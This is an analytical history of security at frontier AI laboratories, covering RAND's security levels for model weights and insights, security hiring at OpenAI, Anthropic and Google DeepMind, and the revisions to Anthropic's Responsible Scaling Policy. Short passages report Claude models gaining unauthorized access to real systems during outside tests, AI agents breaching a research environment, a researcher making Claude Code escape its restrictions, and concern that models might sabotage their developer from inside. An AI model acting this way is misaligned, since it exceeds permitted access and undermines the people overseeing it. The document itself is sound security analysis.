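The authors picked out eight urgent measures for frontier laboratories:

- write a security plan that covers every serious way of stealing the weights
- move all copies of the weights to a few closely monitored systems
- reduce the number of people with access to them
- make it harder to copy weights through the software that uses them
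- set up an insider-threat programme
- build several layers of defence
- hire outside experts to simulate realistic attacks
- adopt confidential computing

The report judged that laboratories could put most of these measures in place within about a year if they made it a priority, and that none had yet done so comprehensively. RAND's press release made a stronger claim, that all of the measures were feasible within a year and none was widely implemented, although the report had singled out confidential computing as harder than the rest.

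This finding matters more to the history than the longer lists do, because earlier warnings had lacked such evidence from inside the laboratories. Fourteen of the 32 experts worked at frontier companies, so RAND had a good basis for saying that important, achievable work remained undone. Apart from confidential computing, a good security team in 2024 would have understood nearly everything on the list, which suggests that the companies lacked staff, time or willingness more than knowledge. Security staff gain from larger budgets and might exaggerate the need, but they would have found it awkward to tell RAND that their own employers had neglected basic measures if that were untrue.

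Nevo and colleagues said that SL5, the highest level, was not currently possible. Developing and installing the necessary protection might take, for example, five years, and would probably require help from the national security community. Their design kept the weights on an isolated network except when a company was serving customers, and they wanted new hardware that would answer customers' questions without ever releasing the weights.

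Five years from May 2024 is 2029, but in late 2023 Nevo had thought that models might matter greatly to national security within two years. If both estimates were right, leading states would have strong reasons to steal a model for several years before any laboratory could reliably stop them. Neither estimate was precise, but this possible gap was why the authors wanted the slow work to start early. They also doubted that companies would start it without being asked.

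### What the experts disagreed about

The experts largely agreed about what SL1 and SL2 should contain. They disagreed about the details of SL3 and had widely different views of the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

Both extremes give laboratories a reason not to pay for the highest levels. If SL3 stops everyone, SL4 and SL5 are unnecessary, and if nothing stops the strongest states, SL5 is a waste of money. The case for the expensive levels depends on the middle position, that more protection reduces the number of attackers who can succeed. Nevo defended that position to Rodriguez and Harris, arguing that security can never be perfect but can certainly be better.

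The experts also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that a laboratory couldn't protect its model without cutting the number to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or impossible. Nevo's calculation that a leak was more likely than not with 50 trusted employees supports the stricter view. The report suggested that better software could ease the conflict by letting many people work with a model without being able to copy it.

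The experts also disagreed about limiting the rate at which data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Some considered a limit extremely useful and easy to work with, while others thought it would fail to stop thieves and would severely obstruct legitimate work. Anthropic later adopted such a limit, which is some evidence that a company serving many customers can operate with one, although it doesn't show how well the limit would work against a capable thief.

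An average score can hide much of this disagreement. If half the experts thought a route almost impossible and half thought it almost certain, the average would be 3, the same as if they had all thought the chance about even. Opinions varied most about the strongest attackers and about routes outside ordinary computing, such as spying and physical break-ins.

RAND also disregarded any estimate that known cases contradicted, such as a claim that a grade of attacker could not do something it had already done. This is sensible, but it probably raised the scores, because known cases mostly correct estimates that are too low. A public case is unlikely to disprove an overestimate of a secret capability. Secret attacks have the opposite effect on the scores, because experts who don't know about them will tend to guess too low.

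Others objected that capable models were already free to download. William Falcon, head of the software company Lightning AI, told VentureBeat that it was "too late" to worry about leaks. VentureBeat also cited researchers at Stanford and Princeton who had found only limited evidence that openly available models added to existing risks. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's head of security, agreed that the open models of the time did not pose the dangers that most concerned his company.

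Nevo and colleagues tried to keep this dispute out of their work. They defined their levels by what it takes to stop a given attacker and left others to decide which models are worth the cost. This allowed people who disagreed about the danger of AI to use the same scale, but it also meant that a company could accept the whole study and conclude that its current model needed only SL2.

### A scale that others could use

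Before 2024, outsiders had no shared measure to test a critic's claim that a laboratory's security was weak or the laboratory's reply that it invested heavily in security. RAND's security levels let people describe how far a laboratory fell short. For example, a company that can stop only OC2 attackers is two levels short if experts judge that its model will attract OC4 attackers. Laboratories could refer to the same levels in their safety policies, and by 2026 companies, researchers and journalists were using them to argue about which level each laboratory had reached.

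RAND and the study's authors did much to spread the scale themselves. In an essay published by IFP, a Washington think tank, some of the study's authors called for a national "sprint" to bring American AI systems to SL5. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* gives a design for SL5 data centers in which companies could run trained models. The scale also spread without their help. In *AI Weights*, the trade publication SecurityWeek presented the study to security professionals as a new framework.

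RAND's report called it difficult and even controversial to decide which real systems meet its security levels, because circumstances differ and experts disagree, and it offered no procedure for certification. A company that claims to be at SL3 might mean that it has completed the report's whole list of measures for that level, that it has done something it considers equivalent, or that it believes it could stop a criminal gang. The abbreviation can also confuse people outside AI, because an international standard for industrial control systems already used SL for its own security levels.

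### Old acquaintances and new experts

The study has several links to people who had argued for security careers. The authors thanked Lennart Heim and Holden Karnofsky for contributions to "editing, reviewing, and strategic thinking" in acknowledgements that RAND added in June 2024, after publication. Heim had written the 2022 forum post with Jeffrey Ladish, and Karnofsky, the co-founder of Open Philanthropy, had recommended security jobs in 2023. Paul Christiano, who had written about security and alignment before 2019, was one of 18 experts who agreed to be named.

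RAND funded the study with what it called "gifts from RAND supporters". The study doesn't name them, so it doesn't show whether Open Philanthropy paid for any of the work. In 2019 Open Philanthropy had wanted an expert who could help protect both biological and AI research. Five years later, a RAND centre concerned with both subjects produced the most detailed plan yet for protecting AI research.

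The study isn't fully independent confirmation that laboratory security deserved more attention, because people who already believed this helped to shape it. The technical judgments have a wider basis. The named experts include Clinton; Phil Venables, who ran security at Google Cloud; Chris Inglis, a former US national cyber director; and Anne Neuberger, a senior White House official for cybersecurity. RAND noted that not all of the experts supported every conclusion. Still, the subject had moved from acquaintances on a discussion forum to people who had run defences for governments and large companies.

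### Protecting know-how

Nevo and colleagues covered only weights but acknowledged that laboratories also needed to protect their source code, training data and model designs. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in June 2024 that stolen know-how was the more immediate danger. RAND's full study of that problem, by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, came out on 20 July 2026, almost 26 months after the first report. Nevo and Henry Bradley worked on both reports.

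Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept the five attacker grades and listed 44 routes in nine categories. They also defined five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, alongside the levels for weights. A laboratory might choose different levels for its weights and its methods. For instance, if it thought spies were more likely to go after the weights, it could protect them against standard state operations and protect its methods only against lone professionals. But a laboratory can't ignore its weights altogether, because someone who obtains them can work out some of the methods behind the model.

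People matter even more to the security of methods than to that of weights, because a researcher can use a model without being able to copy it but can't work without knowing the methods. Participants in the second study considered it highly feasible for attackers of every grade, including amateurs, to spy through people or exploit weaknesses in a company's staff and procedures. In the 2024 table, an amateur had less than a 20% chance of success on every route that worked through people, except tricking someone into giving up access. The two sets of estimates come from different experts and concern different targets, but the contrast makes sense because persuading an employee to steal a file is much harder than hearing one mention a useful idea. Employees can also reveal insights by accident, in a conference talk or a chat with friends at another company.

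Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose compartmentalization as the main remedy, which means dividing knowledge so that few people have all of it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 researchers know a complete training method and each has a 1% chance of leaking it. The chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%. If the company splits the method into four parts and gives each part to a different group of 50, the chance that all four leak is about 2%. This assumes that leaks are independent and that each part is useless without the others. In practice, a rival may be able to guess a missing part, and some managers will need to know the whole method.

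The measures become much more demanding at higher levels. ISL1 and ISL2 are ordinary good practice, which, according to the report, most frontier laboratories might already have in place. ISL3 adds formal rules for classifying information, separate networks, checks on suppliers and a programme against insider threats. At ISL4 and ISL5 a laboratory might need shielded rooms, vetting to government standards, and restrictions on where researchers travel and whom they talk to, and it might need the government's help to do all this.

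Protecting insights conflicts with productivity more than protecting weights does, because improving a method usually requires knowing what colleagues have tried. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues described what it would take to protect a given insight from a given attacker, without saying that laboratories should accept the lost productivity. They advised any laboratory that might eventually want the highest levels of security to start planning its buildings, vetting and supply chains immediately, since these could take years.

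## Hiring security staff at the laboratories

By the end of 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all hired experienced executives to run their security, and Anthropic had advertised for specialists in cloud servers, cryptography and foreign hackers. The companies don't publish how many security staff they employ, so the evidence of growth comes from appointments, job advertisements and a few remarks in company statements. This evidence allows a rough test of Zabel and Muehlhauser's 2019 forecasts of how many such jobs there would be.

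### Who ran security, and when

OpenAI made its first security hire, Matt Knight, in 2020, according to Storyboard18 (2026). It was then a small research laboratory preparing to launch GPT-3 and an experimental service that let outside developers use the model. When it withheld GPT-2 in 2019, it had not yet hired a security specialist to protect the model, and other engineers presumably looked after the servers.

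In September 2024 OpenAI promoted Knight to chief information security officer (CISO). A month later it hired Dane Stuckey, previously CISO at the data-analysis company Palantir, to share the job, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Brings On Security Executive Dane Stuckey From Palantir* (2024). Knight later became vice president of security products, the title used in Fordham University's *Fireside Chat*, and announced in January 2026 that he was leaving. Storyboard18 still called him CISO, but he had been leading work on Aardvark, which uses AI to make software more secure, so Stuckey was presumably running OpenAI's own security by then.

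OpenAI also appointed Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command, to its board in June 2024. OpenAI said his first priority would be the Safety and Security Committee, which makes recommendations to the full board. The company expected him to help protect it from increasingly sophisticated attackers, according to Fortune's *OpenAI just beefed up its security credibility* (2024). A director can question managers about state hackers and support a larger budget, but he doesn't secure the systems himself, so the appointment is better evidence that OpenAI recognized the threat than that it was protected against it.

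Anthropic first relied on outside help with security. Jeffrey Ladish, who co-wrote the 2022 forum post on AI and security, worked on its security programme through his own consultancy, Gordian, according to Foresight Institute's *Jeffrey Ladish*. Its first CISO, Jason Clinton, arrived in April 2023 after more than a decade at Google. Cohesity's *Jason Clinton* says he last led security for Chrome's infrastructure there, defending it against "advanced persistent threats" (patient, well-resourced hackers who often work for states). A Google team leader with the same job started a security book club for effective altruists that month, so Clinton was probably the organizer. If so, Anthropic's first head of security came from the small circle that had been promoting security careers, though he already had the skills.

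Anthropic later gave the top post to Vitaly Gudanets and made Clinton his deputy. Gudanets had been CISO of Netflix for nearly four years and before that spent more than a decade at Google, according to Hill's *Anthropic Expands Security Team With CISO Hire From Netflix*. Clinton was still CISO when he ran for the board of the standards body OASIS (2025), so the change came in 2025 or later. The Stack reported that Anthropic was then hiring widely across security, and that a researcher had recently found ways to make Claude Code, the company's programming tool, read sensitive files and escape its restrictions.

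Vijay Bolina was CISO of Google DeepMind from December 2019 to August 2025, according to The Org's *Vijay B*. He had earlier helped organizations defend critical infrastructure and intellectual property against states, according to the SANS Institute. John "Four" Flynn became DeepMind's vice president of security in May 2024. He had previously been a CISO at Amazon and Uber and director of information security at Facebook, according to SecurityWeek's *CISO Conversations*. DeepMind can also draw on Google's security staff, so a count of its own team would understate how many people protect its models.

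Clinton and Gudanets had both worked in security at Google, as the 2019 post advised, but they did so for their own reasons and long before they joined Anthropic. Anthropic hired people who already had this experience for its most senior security jobs.

### What the jobs required and paid

In mid-2024 Anthropic's *Engineering Manager, Security* called the company's security engineering team "small but growing". Anthropic's *Team Pillars*, a later guide for applicants hosted outside the company's website, describes nine security teams but doesn't give their sizes. One team manages the credentials that control access to model weights, customer data and training data. Another investigates break-ins and insider threats, and two work on hardware and operating systems.

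One Anthropic advertisement from 2024 asked for at least 15 years of software development experience with a focus on security. A student who began a career because of the 2019 post could not have met that requirement until 2034. The recruit would help build "multi-party authorization", which requires several people to approve a sensitive action. Leopold Aschenbrenner called for the same kind of control in his June 2024 essays, so a laboratory was already planning to work on at least one of his proposals.

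Other jobs required much less experience. OpenAI's *Security Engineer, Insider Threat Detection & Response* position called for at least five years in a related role. Someone who promptly followed the 2019 advice could have had that by about 2024. The engineer would look for staff who misuse their access or steal intellectual property, work with the personnel and legal departments on investigations, and be expected to catch cases like Linwei Ding's copying at Google.

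OpenAI offered $266,000 to $385,000 a year plus equity for that role. Anthropic offered $405,000 to $485,000 for a *Security Labs Engineer*. Even without equity, both salaries are within the range that Open Philanthropy had been competing against. At the middle of Anthropic's range, 75 engineers would cost about $33 million a year in salary, less than half the estimated cost of training GPT-4.

### Customers or catastrophe

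Any company with large revenue hires security staff. It has to keep customers' data private, pass audits and prevent fraud, and business customers may otherwise refuse to buy from it. The timing of OpenAI's hires fits this explanation, because it hired Knight as it prepared its first commercial service and Stuckey when it had hundreds of millions of users. SecurityWeek's *Dane Stuckey Joins OpenAI as CISO* quotes a statement in which Stuckey explained why his work was important. He mentioned compliance and protecting users before the development of safe AGI, meaning AI roughly as capable as people across most tasks.

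Clinton's job at Anthropic also looked fairly ordinary. It covered compliance, physical security, IT, and detecting and responding to attacks. The unusual part was making sure the company had the safeguards its Responsible Scaling Policy required for more dangerous models.

The advertisements give stronger evidence of concern about theft. Anthropic wanted a threat-intelligence specialist with "deep, demonstrable knowledge" of particular state or advanced criminal hackers, including their tools and targets. Its *Staff+ Software Security Engineer* advertisement says that the security engineering team designs the cryptography protecting model weights and training data. The Security Labs advertisement says that AI will be among the most heavily targeted technologies in the world and will eventually need security "well beyond where the industry operates today". A company that only wanted to pass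 audits would have no reason to hire for a standard that its competitors don't meet.

Even so, one job often serves both purposes. Anthropic advertised for a manager of its cloud security team to design controls for "model weights, customer data, and training datasets". The same system for approving access can stop an employee from reading a customer's messages and from copying a model. Banks and defence contractors also recruit people who understand state hackers, and a company might guard a file that cost tens of millions of dollars simply because it is valuable property. The advertisements are also meant to attract applicants, some of whom choose Anthropic because it talks about catastrophic risk.

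Spending that customers don't reward is a better test of how seriously a laboratory takes security. In early April 2026, Anthropic's security team began a company-wide effort to strengthen its defences, and product teams paused most new features. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), one reason was that its Mythos model had become capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. A company concerned only with this year's revenue would be reluctant to pause new features, though a serious break-in would also reduce its revenue.

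Commercial growth probably explains most of the security jobs at these companies, including OpenAI's early ones. Concern about theft explains some of the specialities, especially at Anthropic, and perhaps how early Anthropic hired for them and how much it spent. Many of the jobs would exist under either explanation, so the advertisements can't be used to tell how many are due to each.

### Borrowed engineers and outside firms

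As part of the April effort, Anthropic temporarily moved roughly 150 product engineers to "security, reliability, and privacy". Some researchers also left model training for a time to work on safeguards and security. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its previous work, and most had met them by early summer.

The figure of 150 includes engineers working on reliability and privacy as well as security, so it's unclear from Anthropic's statement how many worked on preventing theft. If all 150 stayed for three months and spent a third of their time on security, they did about 12 person-years of security work, though the true amount could be several times larger or smaller.

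Anthropic's decision to use product engineers fits the warning of the career mentor who thought good engineers could do much of this work without becoming specialists. It also shows that a laboratory can expand its security effort much faster than one would expect from the job market. A company with many capable engineers can reassign some of them within weeks if it has enough specialists to direct them and is willing to delay its products.

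Laboratories also hire outside security firms. Dan Lahav, the Pattern Labs chief executive who wrote the 2024 weights report with Nevo and colleagues, still runs the company, now called Irregular. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that researchers from another firm, Cathedral, would work with its own teams and use OpenAI's models to look for weaknesses in its defences. RAND had recommended outside tests of this kind.

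An outside tester may notice things that employees have stopped seeing, but the client usually decides what to test and what to publish. In OpenAI's announcement, Cathedral's chief executive praised the company for "setting an important example" before the exercise had begun, though he had a commercial reason to praise a client. Outsiders will learn little from the exercise unless OpenAI publishes what Cathedral finds.

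### Scoring the 2019 forecasts

In 2019 Zabel and Muehlhauser estimated demand at about 3 to 15 people, and thought it would probably pass 25 by 2029 and could plausibly pass 75. With two and a half years left, whether demand has reached those levels depends on which jobs are counted.

Some jobs clearly don't count. In October 2026 OpenAI hired Graham Seamans to lead sales for its cybersecurity business (Arroyo, 2026, *OpenAI poaches another SpaceX sales lead for cybersecurity business*). His job is to sell security products to other companies, which doesn't directly protect OpenAI's models. Engineers on a three-month loan and board members don't count either. Vacancies do count, because the forecasts were about demand. The table gives estimates for the remaining jobs under three definitions.

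| Jobs that count | More than 25? | More than 75? |
|---|---|---|
| Any permanent job securing a frontier laboratory's own systems | Almost certainly | Very probably |
| Only those that help protect weights or methods from capable thieves | Probably | Possibly |
| Only those that exist mainly to reduce catastrophic risk | Uncertain | Probably not |

Under the first definition, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind would together pass 25 with an average of only nine people each, and 75 with an average of 26. Companies with hundreds of millions of users or many large business customers very likely employ that many. The second definition excludes, for example, people who only prepare documents for auditors. The nine teams in Anthropic's guide could probably supply most of the 25, since several of them control access to the weights or secure the machines that run the models. Under the third definition,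 the Security Labs engineer seems to qualify, but it is hard to name many others.

The second definition is closest to what Zabel and Muehlhauser meant. Their phrase "GCR-reduction-focused roles", where GCR stands for global catastrophic risk, sounds like the third definition. But they also argued that an ordinary member of a leading AI project's security team could do a lot of good, and many of those people would never describe their job as preventing a catastrophe. Under the second definition, demand has probably passed 25 well before the deadline, and may also have passed 75.

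The estimate for 2019 is harder to judge. Bolina became CISO at DeepMind six months after the post, and OpenAI made its first security hire the following year, so two of the leading laboratories wanted experienced people at about that time. But two known appointments are consistent with demand for anywhere from 3 to 15 people.

Passing 25 also isn't strong evidence that Zabel and Muehlhauser were good forecasters. The figure was low for a field that was likely to grow, and somebody who only expected AI companies to become large would have got it right too. A forecast of how many jobs would stay empty would have been a better test, since they based their advice on a shortage. By 2023 laboratories were telling 80,000 Hours that security posts were hard to fill, but the advertisements don't show how long posts stayed open or how many people applied.

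### A larger team and a safer laboratory

A security team can grow while a company becomes easier to attack. Anthropic began its April effort because it had concluded that "our exposure was growing faster than our defenses". Its staff were using autonomous AI agents on a scale that its older methods of controlling access couldn't handle, and it was adding new infrastructure quickly. If a hypothetical company went from 10 security staff and 200 machines to 30 staff and 1,200 machines, its team would triple, but each person would look after 40 machines instead of 20.

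Hiring security engineers also adds insiders, who often need wide access to do their jobs. This is why Open Philanthropy had been so cautious about choosing one. Anthropic said its April effort reduced the number of people and automated accounts with permanent access to systems that hold weights. That leaves fewer employees a spy could usefully bribe, a change that is not reflected in headcount.

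Extra staff help only with the problems they work on. Anthropic admitted that its effort had missed evaluations, the tests that measure what its models can do, particularly those run by other organizations. On 30 July 2026, soon after most of its teams had met their criteria, it disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during such tests. An outside organization's test environment had mistakenly been left connected to the internet. Anthropic said its internal security had not contributed to the incidents, and no weights were stolen, but better checks on its partners might have prevented them.

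Automation makes headcounts misleading in the other direction, because a team of 50 with automated tools might do more than a team of 100 without them. *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* (Help Net Security, August 2026) reported that AI systems sort almost all of OpenAI's initial security alerts before a person sees them, while people remain responsible for the most important decisions. Anthropic says that a tool that reads a project's design and suggests likely weaknesses saved most of its application security team's time. However, the companies chose what to report, and neither published how many real attacks its tools had missed.

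The little public evidence suggests that hiring had not solved the laboratories' security problems. In December 2026 the Financial Times reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3 on RAND's scale. Daily Sabah noted that Reuters could not verify the report.

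## Security promises in the laboratories' own safety policies

Well before newspapers tried to rate OpenAI and Anthropic on RAND's scale, the laboratories had begun publishing promises about how well they would protect their models. Anthropic published the first, in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. It has since rewritten the policy's security promise several times, usually weakening it.

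### What Anthropic promised in 2023

In the first version of the policy, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled loosely on the US government's safety levels for handling dangerous germs. It put Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if access to it substantially raised the risk of a catastrophe, such as an attack that killed thousands of people, compared with what search engines and textbooks already made possible. A model would also reach ASL-3 if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks testing whether it could survive and spread without human help.

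Anthropic wrote this definition with theft in mind. It expected that a thief could remove a model's trained refusals for less than 1% of the cost of training the model, so it decided to judge models by what they could do once those refusals were removed.

Anthropic promised to make its security strong enough, before training an ASL-3 model, that criminals and other non-state attackers would be unlikely to steal the weights and states could not steal them "without significant expense". It also promised to protect algorithmic insights by limiting knowledge of its training methods to the staff who needed it. If its models improved faster than its safeguards, it would pause training. Anthropic thought these constraints might start to matter within a year or two, and it first had to meet the ASL-3 standard about 20 months after making the promises.

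An appendix outlined the security measures, which Anthropic had taken from a draft of RAND's report on securing model weights. Anthropic would store the weights centrally, let staff use them only through controlled software, require several people to approve sensitive actions, set traps for intruders, and keep a permanent team of its own hackers to look for weaknesses. It described the appendix as a preview and promised that, once RAND published the report, it would provide "a more comprehensive list" of the measures it had put in place.

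### Whether the fuller list appeared

RAND published its report on 30 May 2024. On 15 October Anthropic replaced the policy with version 2.0, and critics pointed out that the fuller list had never appeared. They were right that Anthropic had not published exactly what it promised, but on the day it released the new policy it had published something close, a description of 17 groups of planned security controls on a separate web page. One of the critics had missed this page and welcomed it after finding it.

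Some of the descriptions are fairly specific. Nobody at Anthropic would have permanent, high-level access to the model weights. An employee who needed them would have to give a reason, confirm the request with a physical security device and get a colleague's approval, and would then receive temporary access with the fewest possible permissions. Staff computers would run only approved software. Anthropic would also plant fake model weights so that it could detect anyone who opened them.

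Anthropic called these descriptions "non-binding" and said that many of the controls were already in place, without saying which. In 2023 it had promised to list what it had done. Readers could therefore learn what Anthropic considered good security, but not how much of it the company had. Anthropic said it was balancing openness against the danger of helping attackers, a sensible concern that applied equally when it made the original promise.

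### Naming attackers instead of measures

In version 2.0, Anthropic replaced its commitments to particular security measures with a promise to be "highly protected" against most attackers who tried to steal the weights. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), a later version that kept most of this text, lists these attackers, including criminal gangs, terrorists, corporate spies, Anthropic's own employees (with some exceptions), and state hackers who use broad, untargeted campaigns. It excludes states that specifically target Anthropic and about ten other groups with the resources of a state.

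Anthropic excluded these attackers because it expected tests to confirm that an ASL-3 model would not make them much more dangerous. A government with its own weapons scientists gains little from a model that can teach a science graduate to make a known weapon. This reasoning is sound for weapons, but a state might also steal a model to catch up in AI, and the weights would be useful for that even if they taught its scientists nothing about weapons. In 2023 Anthropic had promised to make theft expensive even for states, but a year later it promised to stop only those that were not trying very hard to steal from it.

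Anthropic also dropped the promise in its ASL-2 standard to protect its models from distillation, reasoning that models at that level were not yet dangerous. Its 2026 accusations against three Chinese laboratories show that it still cared about distillation, but for a year or more it had no public commitment to prevent it.

The 2024 version included one number, an expectation that 5–10% of employees would work on security or closely related tasks. Anthropic had said in May 2024 that about 8% of its staff already did such work, so the expectation didn't commit it to expanding its security team faster than the rest of the company.

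Observers disagreed about whether the rewrite was an improvement. Some thought Anthropic had replaced a list of measures that outsiders could hold it to with a general request for trust. Others replied that nobody yet knew which measures would be best, so a company that committed to a fixed list might waste money on the wrong ones. They also thought it more important to state clearly which attackers the defences should stop, which version 2.0 did much better. This argument changed one critic's mind. There is a good case for promising results instead of specific measures, but it depends on someone independent checking the results. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decided whether the company had met the standard. About once a year, an outside reviewer would check whether the company had followed its procedures, but not how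 secure it was.

### The insiders Anthropic left out

On 14 May 2025 Anthropic changed a footnote in its safety policy so that its ASL-3 standard covered fewer insider threats. Days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard. The old footnote had excluded only highly sophisticated employees working for a foreign state. The new one excluded every employee working for a state and every "sophisticated" insider, defined as anyone who has permanent access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access.

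This definition depends on access to the weights, not skill. An engineer who handles the weights every day counts as sophisticated even without knowing anything about spying, while a talented hacker in the sales department counts as a "basic" insider. The standard therefore no longer covered the employees with the most opportunity to steal the weights, though it still covered those with the least. RAND, by contrast, had put insiders in the same grade as criminal gangs and expected a company at SL3 to stop both.

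Critics suspected that Anthropic had made the change because it would soon have to meet the standard and could not. They also argued that the exception might let in many outsiders, since a hacker who takes over an employee's account can do whatever that employee can.

Anthropic gave its reasons in a list of changes, reproduced in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). It argued that the danger from biological weapons at this level came from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. That was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a trick that reliably gets past a model's refusals, than through theft. It also said that only a few employees were capable of stealing the weights. The standard also applied to models that could automate the work of a junior AI researcher. Anthropic worried that these models would sabotage the company from inside, which doesn't require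 anyone to steal them.

The argument about numbers holds if the thief keeps the model weights or sells them to one buyer, but not if the thief posts them online, as someone did with Meta's LLaMA. Anthropic can fix a jailbreak once it learns of it, but it can't recall stolen weights. In 2023 the company had taken a different view, warning that theft by a single malicious or careless actor would create a significant risk of catastrophe.

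The worry about hijacked accounts is harder to judge. Anthropic may have meant the standard to cover an outside criminal who uses an employee's password, since the attacker is still a criminal, but it didn't say so. The planned controls from October 2024 would help, since a stolen password alone would not be enough to reach the weights.

Anthropic's explanation also doesn't account for the timing. Under the policy, Anthropic could already have handled a standard it couldn't meet in time by using temporary protections of equal strength, such as keeping the weights on an isolated network, or in the worst case by deleting the weights. A company applying a standard for the first time may well find that part of it makes little sense, and should then correct it. Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic needed the exception. Either way, it changed the standard when keeping it might have been expensive,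 which makes its other promises harder to rely on.

### What a slow connection buys

Anthropic's limit on outgoing data is meant to give the company more time to respond to a theft. Copying one terabyte takes about 2.2 hours at one gigabit per second and about 9 days at 10 megabits per second.

The extra time helps only if somebody is watching. If the security team had a hypothetical 30% chance each day of noticing an unusual flow of data, it would catch the 2.2-hour theft about 3% of the time and the 9-day theft about 96%.

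A thief can improve these odds by compressing the file, and the Mistral model that leaked in 2024 was a compressed copy. If the thief can shrink one terabyte to a quarter of its size and accept somewhat worse answers, copying takes 2.3 days at the slower speed, and the chance of detection falls to about 56%. An employee who can raise the rate limit or knows a way around it could have an even better chance of escaping detection. The limit therefore works better against the outsiders the ASL-3 standard still covers than against some of the insiders the standard excludes.

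### Why Anthropic gave up promising the highest protection

Until 2026, Anthropic's policy still made a much more ambitious promise for later models. If a model could dramatically speed up AI progress, the company would at minimum protect it against theft by states, as part of an ASL-4 standard it planned to define later.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic published version 3.0 of the policy, which dropped this promise. In a post explaining the change, Anthropic (2026) said that it had met the ASL-3 standard alone at reasonable cost, but that higher levels might be impossible to meet without collective action. As an example, it cited RAND's judgment that SL5 was not currently achievable and would probably require government help.

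Anthropic had also hoped that other companies and governments would act once a model crossed a danger threshold. They had not done so, partly because Anthropic's tests were too ambiguous to show that a model had definitely crossed one, and partly because American politics had turned towards competitiveness and economic growth. Anthropic could have defined the higher levels loosely enough to meet them easily, but it thought that would defeat the policy's purpose.

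The policy itself gives another reason. If one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research at the frontier.

For security, the strength of this argument depends on how similar the leading models are. Suppose three laboratories have equally dangerous models, and a state has an independent 50% chance of stealing each one. The chance that it gets at least one is 87.5%. If one laboratory makes theft impossible at great expense, the chance falls only to 75%, because the state can still steal from the other two. But if that laboratory's model is far ahead of the others, protecting it removes nearly all the danger. Anthropic allowed for this case by promising that if it had clear evidence that no competitor would soon match a highly capable model of its own, it would delay development until it could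 make a strong argument that the model was safe. It also promised to match its competitors if all of them had strong protections.

RAND's judgment about SL5 is weaker support for the change, because Anthropic recommended that the whole industry reach roughly SL4 for the most dangerous models, and RAND had not called SL4 impossible.

The recommendation may also be too low for its stated purpose. Anthropic wanted to keep even the most capable states from gaining a dangerous ability by stealing a model that could upset the global balance of power. But a state would presumably make stealing such a model a top priority, and on RAND's scale, stopping a top-priority operation takes SL5.

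Under version 3.0, Anthropic promises to keep its protections at least as strong as the ASL-3 ones, to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and to maintain a public list of safety goals called the Frontier Safety Roadmap, which it describes as "not hard commitments". An earlier promise to stop state hackers from stealing a certain kind of model has become a promise to research how to stop them and report the results.

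The change required some outside review. When a risk report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version, at least one outside reviewer must see a nearly complete version and publish an assessment. In April 2026 Anthropic also let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that it consults about the policy, request such reviews and approve the reviewers.

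### The security goals and their status

In its first Roadmap, from February 2026, Anthropic promised to begin one to three "moonshot" security projects by 1 April. *Previous goals*, Anthropic's archive of retired goals, lists seven candidates, including continuous vetting of staff in high-risk jobs and a system in which even researchers would use models without direct access to the weights.

By 2 April Anthropic had chosen two projects. One was a small mock-up of how the company would work under extreme security, with isolated networks and physical protection, to find out how much this would reduce productivity. The other was a way of proving that a model's output came from a particular set of weights, which would reveal whether an attacker had secretly altered the model. It could also make it harder to smuggle out stolen weights disguised as replies to customers. Anthropic did not choose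 another candidate, which would have identified its most valuable algorithmic insights and looked for ways to protect them better.

The mock-up was soon delayed. Anthropic had planned to finish an inventory of the parts it would need by 15 May, but on 5 May it moved the date to 30 September so that staff could work on more ordinary improvements. The company-wide security effort, by then a month old, had already taken engineers away from product work. Anthropic also said it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years, when it thought powerful AI might arrive. Both RAND's design for SL5 and Leopold Aschenbrenner's proposals had relied on them.

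On 19 October Anthropic reported that it had "broadly achieved" both projects. It had built test environments and listed the controls it needed, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments "in the near future". It admitted that it had not focused on the physical security part of the mock-up. The check on outputs was working on models in everyday use, and had so far found one extremely rare, harmless fault.

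Two larger goals were still open.

| Goal | Target date | What Anthropic means to do |
|---|---|---|
| "Leveling up across the board" | 1 July 2027 | Complete a "strong majority" of a list of improvements that protect the weights and the training process |
| "Eyes on everything" | 1 January 2027 | Keep central records of all critical AI development, and use AI to search them for threats, including suspicious behaviour by staff or by AI systems |

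In October Anthropic added the physical security of data centres to the first of these goals, because it was building more of its own. This goal bears most directly on theft, but its target date may be too late. Anthropic thinks its systems could plausibly automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. States would then have the strongest reason to steal them, but the improvements aren't due until the middle of that year.

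The Roadmap is easier to check than the old standard in one respect, because it includes dates and Anthropic publishes its delays. But the company sets the goals, decides for itself whether it has met them, and removes some details from the public version.

### A mixture of success and failure

Holden Karnofsky, the Open Philanthropy co-founder who recommended security jobs in 2023, later joined Anthropic and defended the new version of its safety policy. He called the policy's effect on information security a mix of success and failure. He isn't a neutral judge, since he works for the company and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei.

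Karnofsky presented the revision mainly as a way to correct design flaws. He thought the old policy had created bad incentives. For instance, if deciding that a model had crossed a threshold triggered an obligation the company couldn't meet, its managers had a reason to conclude that the model wasn't dangerous. He also thought that political support for slowing AI had fallen far short of what he and others had hoped. He argued that a completely new kind of policy was always likely to change beyond recognition.

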